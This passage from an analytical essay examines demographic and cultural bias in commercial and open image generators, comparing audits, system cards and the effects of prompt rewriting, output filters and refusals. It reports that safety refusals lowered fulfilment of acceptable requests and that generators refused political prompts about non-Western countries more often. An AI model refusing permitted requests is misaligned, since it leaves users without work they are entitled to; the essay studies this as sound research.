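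The pooled gender shares for individuals understate the imbalance within prompts. Those shares would give the entropy of 0.74 mentioned earlier, but OpenAI reports only 0.27, so the generator produced mostly men for some prompts and mostly women for others. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. Women made up only 21% of the people, so if each prompt counts equally, at most 21% of the prompts gave only women and at least a third gave only men. The remaining prompts weren't close to balanced either. If OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, those with both genders had an average entropy of about 0.59, which corresponds to roughly 17 people of one gender and three of the other.

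Some of the prompts that gave one-sided results might have given mixed results with more runs, but that matters little to someone who makes one or two pictures.

The same comparison shows how closely each attribute depends on the prompt. The fraction of the uncertainty that disappears once the prompt is known is

1 − (average entropy within prompts) / (entropy of the pooled shares).

For individuals in 4o's images, this figure was about 64% for gender, 33% for race and 25% for skin tone. The most common race was white for most prompts, but the most common gender changed with the subject. DALL·E 3's figure for gender was about 71%, so the link between subject and gender was only slightly weaker in the newer 4o.

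Prompts for groups gave much more balanced results, with 44% women and an entropy of 0.95. Someone who mostly asks for groups might reasonably think OpenAI had solved the problem.

These results only partly support the idea that developers reduce the biases they measure. OpenAI tracked gender, race and skin tone, and all three improved, but men's share of the individuals fell by only seven percentage points, while white people's share fell by 23. OpenAI acknowledged that the pictures still favoured men and planned to add more diverse examples to the last stage of training. Its card for the September 2026 release, ChatGPT Images 2.5, has no demographic figures that would show whether this worked.

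### Disability, poverty and nationality

OpenAI's tests don't cover disability, where stereotyping is still easy to find. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) ran 352 prompts through 17 generators, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, and made 20 pictures per prompt. In all 17, prompts for "a disabled person" mostly produced pictures with wheelchairs, although many disabled people don't use one.

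The word "disabled" also changed who appeared. Older white women were about 11 times as common as in pictures from the same prompts with no disability mentioned, and young white women were less than a third as common. When the researchers' software grouped similar pictures, two groups consisted mainly of wheelchair users. One showed mostly men in public places, and the other mostly women at home or in social settings.

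These figures combine results from the generators, so they don't show how the two commercial ones compare with the rest. Software did all the labelling, and no disabled people rated the pictures. The wheelchair result is hard to attribute to labelling errors, though, because a wheelchair is much easier to recognise than a person's race.

DALL·E 3 may have improved a little on this. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, compared 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. In both DALL·E 3 and SDXL, pictures from the general prompt most resembled those of people with a mobility impairment, but the skew was weaker in DALL·E 3. The two generators differ in many other ways, so OpenAI's safeguards may have played no part in this.

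Generators also still make some countries look poorer than others, as they did in Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of men with their cars. In *GeoDiv* (2026), an analysis of how generators depict different countries, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest on average, and Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK looked wealthiest. The pattern was weaker in FLUX.1, which makes everything look polished.

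Some roads in Nigeria are unpaved, so a difference between pictures of two countries isn't necessarily a stereotype. Bias is clearer when the picture contradicts the prompt. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected harmful pictures found by people in the Global South who were looking for them. One prompt described a boy learning physics at a high school in Jharkhand, an Indian state, and the picture still showed signs of poverty. Participants from Karnataka and Punjab also got pictures of child labour from prompts that didn't call for it.

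There is less evidence about couples and families. One queer artist could not get DALL·E 3 to produce a same-sex couple with the prompt "intimacy".

The evidence fits Bianchi and colleagues' hypothesis but does not confirm it. Stereotypes persist in areas that OpenAI's published tests leave out. But no one has rerun the 2023 prompts on successive versions of one product, which would show whether these stereotypes have faded more slowly than the occupational ones.

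### What people are shown doing

Balancing the numbers of men and women wouldn't remove the bias that Chakraborty and colleagues measured, since every prompt already specified a man or a woman. As described earlier, the images showed men working and women posing. The generators also added details that the prompts hadn't mentioned. They more often gave men the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel, as well as watches and glasses. For a male hairdresser, the setting could change to a barbershop.

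Age was the most consistent difference between images of women and men. Across 20 occupations and four generators, women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators. In three of the four generators, the gap widened as pay rose, so female lawyers and doctors looked especially young compared with their male colleagues.

Adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14–18% of the difference that came from naming an occupation. Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that steers the picture towards chosen concepts, overcorrected so much on two generators that the differences ended up larger than before, and some were reversed. On one of these generators, the overall score was still close to zero because the reversed differences cancelled out the remaining ones. The researchers' own method removed 58–72% of the occupation-specific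 difference but only 29–40% of the age gap.

All four of these generators are open models. The closest evidence on commercial ones comes from *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT Image 1.5, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The researchers wrote 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean that described two people and an event but didn't say who did what. In one example, a truck driver and an optometrist are both present when someone needs help, and one of them doesn't provide it. The researchers asked for each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, then judged whether the result matched the stereotype, contradicted it or left unclear who did what.

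On average, 25.9% of the photographs matched the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that stories reveal bias that doesn't show in photographs, but their figures for neutral results suggest that the difference is more complicated.

| | Matches the stereotype | Contradicts it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
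| Photographs | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Comics | 44% | 38% | 18% |

Far fewer of the comics than the photographs were neutral, because a comic has to show who did what. Among the images that were not neutral, the stereotyped answer was about twice as common as the opposite in photographs, but only slightly more common in comics. The comics were less biased by that measure, but they contained many more stereotypes in total, which may matter more to readers.

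The comics also showed bias in how they explained a character's failure to help. A truck driver who failed to help looked confused or incompetent, while an optometrist was too busy. If an audit recorded only who failed, those two comics would cancel each other out.

Alvero and colleagues also found the racial gap in attractiveness in commercial systems. White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces on both of the study's main automatic measures in all nine generators from consumer platforms, including those of OpenAI, Google and Midjourney.

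### Open models on the same prompts

Open models show roughly what generators produce without a company's prompt rewriting and product filters. Sufian and colleagues ran five of them as downloaded and made 100 pictures for each of ten professions. Four of the models generated only women as nurses and caregivers, and the fifth, SDXL, nearly did. Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 generated only men as CEOs. All of FLUX.1-dev's CEOs were white, and 3% were women.

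No model did best on both race and gender, so someone choosing a generator for its fairness would have to decide which matters more. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest racial mix: in most professions 60–85% of the people it drew were white, and 27% of its lawyers were Black. SDXL had the best gender balance, but 76–95% of the people it drew were white. The abstract describes SDXL's output as comparatively broad, which these figures don't support.

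These results are extreme, but OpenAI's aren't clearly much better. Its generator gave a single gender for more than half of the prompts about individuals. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared GPT-image-1 directly with four versions of Stable Diffusion and found it modestly less biased. For the five occupations with the strongest stereotypes, GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, while the Stable Diffusion versions averaged 84.5%. The 68.5% figure is approximate at best, because the study used only 100 pictures from GPT-image-1 and no whole number of pictures out of 100 gives that percentage.

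The same study shows that one kind of bias can shrink while another grows. Men's share fell from 81% in SDXL to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but white people's share rose slightly, from 60.7% to 62.0%.

### Why do audits disagree?

Three tests of DALL·E 3 gave results so different that they could describe three unrelated products.

| Test | Prompts | Women | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's addendum | Short prompts about individuals | 14% | 90% |
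| Raza and colleagues | Five occupations, ten pictures each | 64% | 4% |
| Ferreira | 80 stories about pastors, judges, poets and rappers | At most 5% | 90% |

The choice of subjects explains part of the difference in the gender results. Two of Raza and colleagues' five occupations were nurse and teacher, while Ferreira's subjects included pastors and judges. But the choice of subjects can't explain why one test found 4% white people and another 90%. Prompt rewriting may have contributed, because OpenAI's system sometimes adds an ethnicity to short prompts and seems to have added none to Ferreira's stories. However, OpenAI's own prompts were short too. OpenAI can also change its hidden instructions without renaming the generator, so two audits of "DALL·E 3" may have tested different systems.

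Differences in how researchers access and prompt a generator also make bias figures hard to compare. Early in 2026, Balestri classed 96.9% of the people in images from GPT Image 1.5 as white, while OpenAI had reported 67% for an earlier generator. These two figures don't establish a trend, because Balestri used four very plain prompts through the API and OpenAI used a wider set. Other researchers paired GPT Image 1.5 with a small language model that rewrote every prompt, so they tested a different system.

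Audits also disagree because they label pictures differently. *Newer Is Not Fairer* counted 76–83% of the teachers generated by three versions of Stable Diffusion, including SDXL, as men. In Sufian and colleagues' audit, labellers saw mostly women among the teachers from most of the models. The two audits tested only some of the same models, and their methods also differed considerably. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used software set to return a gender even if it couldn't find a face, and generated SDXL's pictures at half their intended width and height. One of its authors checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the software on 48, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out errors concentrated in a few occupations.

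For less concrete qualities, human ratings and automatic measures can even rank two generators in opposite orders. Tian and colleagues compared SDXL's and DALL·E 3's pictures of people with mental disorders. An automatic measure rated SDXL's pictures as more negative, while human evaluators rated DALL·E 3's as more negative. The researchers noticed that DALL·E 3 drew richer scenes, which can add both emotional depth and stereotypes.

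Alvero and colleagues found the same disagreement between automatic measures and human raters in trends over time. From version 6 of Midjourney to version 8, the gap in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automatic measures. But in human ratings, it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. *BAFIS*, which collected people's judgements of occupational pictures from five generators, likewise found that standard bias metrics only partly matched those judgements.

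A result for one generator is also weak evidence about another. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked occupations by how differently each generator depicted men and women. The rankings from different generators correlated at only 0.04 to 0.45, so the occupation with the largest difference in one generator could have one of the smallest in another.

### Which safeguard made the difference?

In an invented example, an auditor finds that 31% of a commercial generator's pictures of surgeons show women, up from 20% in the previous version. The company has added prompt rewriting, which adds a gender to half of the prompts, specifying a woman in half of those. It has also added a new output filter, which blocks 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men.

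| Women among the surgeons | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting | 20% | 17.4% |
| With rewriting | 35% | 31.2% |

The auditor sees only the 31.2% and may credit both safeguards, although the filter reduced women's share. The two effects also aren't additive, because rewriting produces more pictures of women for the filter to block. The filter lowers women's share by 2.6 percentage points without rewriting and by 3.8 with it. Real systems have more layers, and a new version usually changes several at once. When OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3, it changed the generator's whole design, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a safeguard caused men's share to fall from 86% to 79%.

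An ablation would fill in the whole table. The developer would keep the generator, prompts and random starting points the same, switch the layers on and off in every combination, and have people label the pictures without knowing which version produced them. Refused prompts and blocked pictures would have to stay in the data, since they may be the effect the test is meant to measure. With separate sets of pictures, detecting the difference between 31.2% and 35% four times out of five would take about 2,400 pictures per version.

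Some safeguards are much easier to test than others. A developer can test an output filter by running it on one set of finished pictures and counting who appears in the ones it would block. Testing prompt rewriting requires two sets of pictures. Testing a training-data filter requires training a second model, as in OpenAI's experiment with GLIDE.

Outsiders can sometimes isolate the effect of prompt rewriting, because some APIs return the rewritten prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and versions that set each scene in a particular country, usually written in a local language. For DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, the rewrites for the United States differed least from the rewrites of prompts that named no country. All three systems added far more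 to prompts for non-Western countries, and often reused the same few stereotypical words whatever the subject.

To test whether these words affected the pictures, the researchers took prompts for the United States, the UK, Australia and India, and the versions that named no country. They gave both the originals and GPT Image 1.5's rewrites to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, keeping all other settings the same. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, so the rewriting was a cause.

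The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in OpenAI's own generator, which may respond to the same words differently. It also concerns how countries look, not how many women or Black people appear. Rewriting could therefore make pictures of doctors more varied while making pictures of India more stereotyped, and anyone who audited only one of these subjects would then misjudge its overall effect.

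Refusals can distort these comparisons too. DALL·E 3 refused 152 of Urman and colleagues' 8,960 prompts even after repeated attempts, and GPT Image 1.5 refused 105. Both were more likely to refuse political scenes set in non-Western or authoritarian countries, a disparity that an audit of only the finished images would miss.

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI tested its safety system with and without the chat model's refusals, using prompts from outside testers who had tried to get past the safeguards. The refusals raised the rate of avoiding prohibited output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the rate of fulfilling acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. The addendum has no such comparison for bias, only one set of results for the new generator.

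## Do the safeguards create unwarranted confidence?

Without published tests of how each safeguard affects bias, people have to judge the safeguards from other evidence, and may trust them too much.

The worry about unwarranted confidence combines three claims: the safeguards leave substantial bias in place, people believe otherwise, and their mistaken belief does harm. Users might check their pictures less carefully, for example, or developers might put off better remedies. Many audits support the claim that bias remains. The claim about belief rests mostly on plausible reasoning and a few interviews, and there is even less evidence that the belief causes harm. Someone could reasonably accept that bias remains and reject the other two claims. For instance, a picture editor who knows that a generator favours men can ask for a woman, so the bias does little damage.

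### What OpenAI publishes

Developers describe their tests of a model in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives a "safe output" rate of 99.1%. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, and an automated grader judged each result ten times to reach a consensus. The company tested the generator in its ordinary "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode that can reason and search the web before drawing.

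| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited images the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Prohibited images the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The 99.1% safety score is easy to mistake for the filters' success rate, but the filters blocked 96.1% of prohibited images. The score is higher because it also counts the 78% of images that didn't break the policy and would have been safe without filters. In thinking mode, the filters missed about three times as large a share of prohibited images, yet the final score was slightly higher. OpenAI had trained that mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the filters had fewer prohibited images to block.

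In its September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI divides the results into nine policy areas: sexual content, hate, violence or gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and a mixed category that includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. With the main model, Sunburst, 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to a prohibited picture that the safeguards would have let through. The figure was 1.41% for a second model, Flare, and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

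OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. The rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst, but those percentages are consistent with a drop from four pictures to one out of 193.

Images 2.0 also did worse in the September test than in its own card, where 0.9% of the images were prohibited but missed by the filters. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed between the tests. The choice of prompts can affect the results. In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that its full safety system avoided prohibited output 97.5% of the time on machine-written adversarial conversations, but 93.2% on prompts meant to reflect real-world use.

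Neither 2026 card contains figures on the gender, race or skin tone of the people in the pictures, although the 2025 addendum did. In that addendum, OpenAI named entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as the key metrics for its future work on gender. The later cards omit both, so readers can't tell whether either has improved.

The 2026 cards also omit how often the system refuses acceptable requests, a figure the addendum reported. The omission would matter for representation if wrongful refusals affected some groups more than others.

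OpenAI may have run all these tests and kept the results private. It doesn't say in the cards why it left them out. The US order on "woke AI" came between the addendum and the 2026 cards. This is only a guess, but a company that sells to federal agencies might prefer not to publicize how it adjusts the race and gender of people in its images.

### What Google publishes

Google's model cards for its image generators contain even less about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describe the kinds of safety testing the company does, but don't report rates of unsafe images or demographic results.

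The model cards are much more detailed about quality. In the Flash-Lite card, from June 2026, Google DeepMind compares nine generators on 13 tests of image generation and editing. The card's known limitations include blurry small text and occasional confusion between left and right, but not demographic bias. The safety policies do cover one form of representational harm by prohibiting hate speech that dehumanises members of protected groups.

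For more about safety, the Flash Image card refers readers to the underlying model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The safety tests listed there measure things like the tone of refusals and the safety of written answers about pictures. They cover the text the model writes, not the pictures the image version generates.

Google DeepMind says on its product page for Nano Banana 2, the consumer name for Flash Image, that it also runs evaluations on "representation". Google therefore appears to have results that it doesn't include in the card, so a missing figure doesn't necessarily mean that Google didn't run the test.

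The table compares what the two companies' image cards contain.

| Image card | Rate of unsafe output | Rate of wrongful refusals | Demographic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Google, three cards, November 2025 to June 2026 | No | No | No |

A gap like this matters less for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can count the people in its pictures.

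### How people could come to trust too much

A generator could be rated 100% safe even if it drew a white man every time a user asked for a doctor, because none of those pictures would break a content policy. Someone who reads that 99.1% of a generator's output is safe may assume that the figure covers bias. This is an easy mistake to make, because categories such as hate and sexual content do cover some demeaning depictions, though not whether a group is left out.

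A score meant to measure stereotypes can mislead in a similar way. When Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts about occupations, the rate at which it found gender stereotypes in the pictures fell from 17.8% to 8.1%. A company could truthfully advertise that as a reduction of more than half, even though the researchers concluded that biases in who appeared as the main subject often persisted.

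People can also draw the wrong conclusion from their own tests. Suppose a generator draws women in 20% of its pictures of CEOs. A user who makes four pictures has a 59% chance of seeing at least one woman, and may decide that the developer has fixed the problem. So few pictures can also make an unbiased generator look biased, since one that draws men and women equally often has a one in eight chance of producing four people of the same gender.

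Generating more images helps only with the prompt being tested. A generator can do well on "a CEO" because its developer worked on occupations, and still show every happy couple as a man and a woman. Different wording can also bring back the skew, as Plitsis and colleagues found with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for balance.

Hidden safeguards can also mislead users, especially companies that build a generator into their own products. Urman and colleagues point out that users typically can't see or turn off prompt rewriting. In its 2023 card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safeguards and could therefore produce different results. A company that tries a generator in a chat app and likes the variety of people in the pictures might not get the same variety when it buys access through the API.

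Term avoidance can make designers too confident that their own work is neutral. A designer who types "a person" can truthfully say they didn't ask for a white man, but the picture may still show one. In Balestri's tests, GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", though most people would choose between these phrases without thinking about gender.

The generator's default can also match what the user already had in mind. Someone who imagines a man has little reason to notice that the generator chose one. Before showing people pictures, Barve and colleagues asked them to describe what they expected to see. Participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity for prompts about occupations or nationalities, but one referred to a manager as "him" and another to a scientist as "he". The second example may not reflect a stereotype, because the participant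 was picturing his roommate, a physics student.

### Do people trust the safeguards?

Those mistakes are plausible, but the audits and experiments described so far don't show that people make them, because none directly measured trust in safeguards. They mostly measured pictures, and where they involved viewers, they measured things like beliefs about occupations, perceived attractiveness or preferences between pictures.

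Barve and colleagues' interviews come closest to answering this question. They interviewed 17 people recruited through Reddit for an hour each. One participant, asked about a Bangladeshi person, said that if the picture showed certain clothes and a beard, "I'll probably just take it that way." People who accept stereotyped pictures so readily may not look for bias. But to keep attention on the pictures, the researchers didn't reveal that they were AI-generated until the end of the interview, so we can't tell from the participants' reactions how much they trusted a generator or its safeguards.

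Some participants were also far from complacent about AI. One feared that generators would worsen stereotypes and keep presenting a white man as the ideal. The same person had struggled to find good pictures of people of colour in a previous job and thought AI might help with that. The group is too small to show how common either attitude is, but it shows that some users expect bias even if they haven't read an audit.

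*Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a policy brief by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that users are often unaware of what the training data contain, including stereotypes and pornography, but gives no figures. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that users trust the safeguards, because many may never have thought about the data or the safeguards.

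Researchers could test the claim directly by giving professional designers the same generator and the same assignment, such as illustrating a careers brochure. One group would see no information about bias, another would see a label such as "tested for bias", and a third would see the actual shares of men and women for a few prompts. The researchers would record how many pictures each designer made, whether the designer changed the prompt to specify gender or race, and who appeared in the final brochure. If designers who saw the vague label checked less and produced more skewed brochures than those who saw no information, that would be strong evidence of harmful overconfidence. Results from the third group would show whether better information prevents it.

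### Could a partial safeguard backfire?

A safeguard that reduces bias in the generator could, in principle, fail to reduce it in the pictures that people publish. This depends on how many users would otherwise have corrected the default. Let w be the share of women the generator draws by default, and c the fraction of pictures for which the user specifies a gender, choosing women half the time. If the generator follows those requests, women's share of the published pictures is

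w′ = 0.5c + w(1 − c).

The table uses invented numbers to compare the effect of a better default with the effect of less careful users.

| | Women by default | Pictures users correct | Women in published pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Safeguard, users just as careful | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| Safeguard, users less careful | 30% | 10% | 32% |
| Safeguard, users correct nothing | 30% | 0% | 30% |

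In the third row, the drop in care cancels all of the safeguard's benefit. In the last row, the published pictures are slightly more skewed than they would have been without the safeguard.

A smaller improvement is easier to cancel. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for pictures of individuals, women's share rose from 14% with an older generator to 21% with a newer one. If users corrected 40% of the older generator's pictures but only about a quarter of the newer one's, that would offset the gain. However, if few people ever correct the default, corrections can't fall by much, and almost any improvement in the generator helps. Knowing how often users specify gender or race on their own would therefore settle much of the argument, even without a survey of trust.

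There is some evidence that skewed pictures can then affect other people, since the experiments with image search and generated faces found modest shifts in viewers' beliefs. The Stanford brief also cites research linking stereotypes to discrimination and to stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because they fear confirming a negative belief about their group. These findings are reasons to care about biased pictures, but they don't show that confidence in safeguards leads people to publish more of them.

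It is also hard to show that overconfidence delays better remedies, because developers have other reasons to wait. For example, OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 without its best-scoring method of prompt rewriting because it was trading off better scores against things like speed, not because it falsely believed the safeguards were good enough.

A partial measure doesn't always stop a developer from going further. OpenAI kept working on bias after its 2022 change to DALL·E 2. But Bianchi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had addressed occupational bias because researchers had studied it, which suggests a narrower danger that success on a familiar problem could make less familiar ones seem less urgent.

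### Are technical fixes enough?

OpenAI acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 system card that bias remains an issue "both with and without mitigations" (p. 7). It also noted that the model tends towards a Western point of view and tends to draw people who match conventional ideals of beauty.

OpenAI's public announcements have sometimes given a more optimistic impression than its technical documents. The 2022 claim that users were "12x more likely" to describe DALL·E 2's people as diverse is easier to remember than a technical caveat. It is unknown whether the claim changed what users believed.

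The Stanford brief goes further and argues that technical fixes are not enough. It says that people can't "prompt-engineer" their way to a fairer future, and that the problems are too complex for users to handle alone. A programmer who wanted to correct racist pictures of pilots or sexist pictures of nurses would have to understand the training data, scan pictures for harm and work out the possible meanings of each one. Existing metrics miss many of these harms. The brief asks policymakers to support research that combines technical tests with the study of social bias and power, and calls for critical reflection on how companies release these systems and how people use them.

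Bianchi and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that no principled, generalisable way of reducing the biases existed. That claim is now too strong for gender and race in pictures of occupations, where Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method reduced bias. But the method worked less well on prompts with different wording, so the concern about generalisation still partly applies.

The brief is also harsher on DALL·E than the team's own research paper. It says that DALL·E "performed similarly to Stable Diffusion" despite OpenAI's safeguards, citing examples such as the African man's run-down house. It omits the paper's finding that DALL·E's images of occupations showed more varied people. A policymaker who read only the brief could wrongly conclude that the safeguards had achieved nothing.

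The brief is right that a picture's effect depends on how it is used as well as on the generator. A picture of a poor family in Nigeria may be appropriate in an article about that family but misleading as the only picture of Africa in a textbook. A filter or a balanced training set can't account for this difference. OpenAI similarly wrote that its analysis of DALL·E 3 covered image generation but not how people would use the pictures.

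OpenAI and the brief agree that bias remains with safeguards in place. They differ mainly over how a company should respond. A partial measure can be worth using if it improves the default and its developer describes it accurately. The case that the safeguards are insufficient is much stronger than the case that they are useless, and a regulator who confused the two might discourage helpful improvements.

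### What disclosure would justify confidence?

OpenAI's 2025 addendum gave only totals for large sets of prompts. A useful bias report would start with the results for each prompt, which would show, for example, whether the mostly male pictures came from a few occupations or from nearly all of them.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of pictures. A developer should test requests drawn at random from real use and keep them separate from those used to tune the system. If none of ten such requests produces badly skewed pictures, up to 26% of similar requests could still do so, at 95% confidence. With 300 requests and no failures, that limit falls to 1%. Ten familiar prompts such as "a doctor" aren't a random sample, so they don't support even the 26% limit.

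The same arithmetic applies to groups that never appear. If none of 20 pictures for a prompt shows a Southeast Asian person, the generator could still show one as often as 14% of the time. With 300 pictures, the limit is again 1%. Reports should therefore give the number of pictures with each percentage, and estimate how often the labelling software makes mistakes.

Readers also need to know which system the developer tested. Urman and colleagues argue that auditors should test the system as people use it, not just the model inside it. Developers can test each safeguard separately and report how often the filters wrongly block pictures of each group. Letting users see the rewritten prompt would also help.

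A developer that publishes all this also has to say what it is aiming for, such as no single gender in more than 80% of the pictures for an ordinary occupation, because otherwise it can describe almost any change as progress. It doesn't have to claim that one demographic mix is correct.

Independent auditors could check the results using prompts that the developer hasn't seen. Barve and colleagues call for such audits and for enforceable fairness benchmarks. If the benchmark's prompts were public, developers could tune their systems to pass, so auditors would need to keep some prompts private and replace them from time to time.

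Bias reports could partly follow the way OpenAI reports safety in its latest system card. OpenAI marks which differences are statistically significant, warns that automated labels may contain errors, and limits its findings to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. A bias report would also need a date, because a developer can change the hidden instructions at any time and would then have to repeat the tests.
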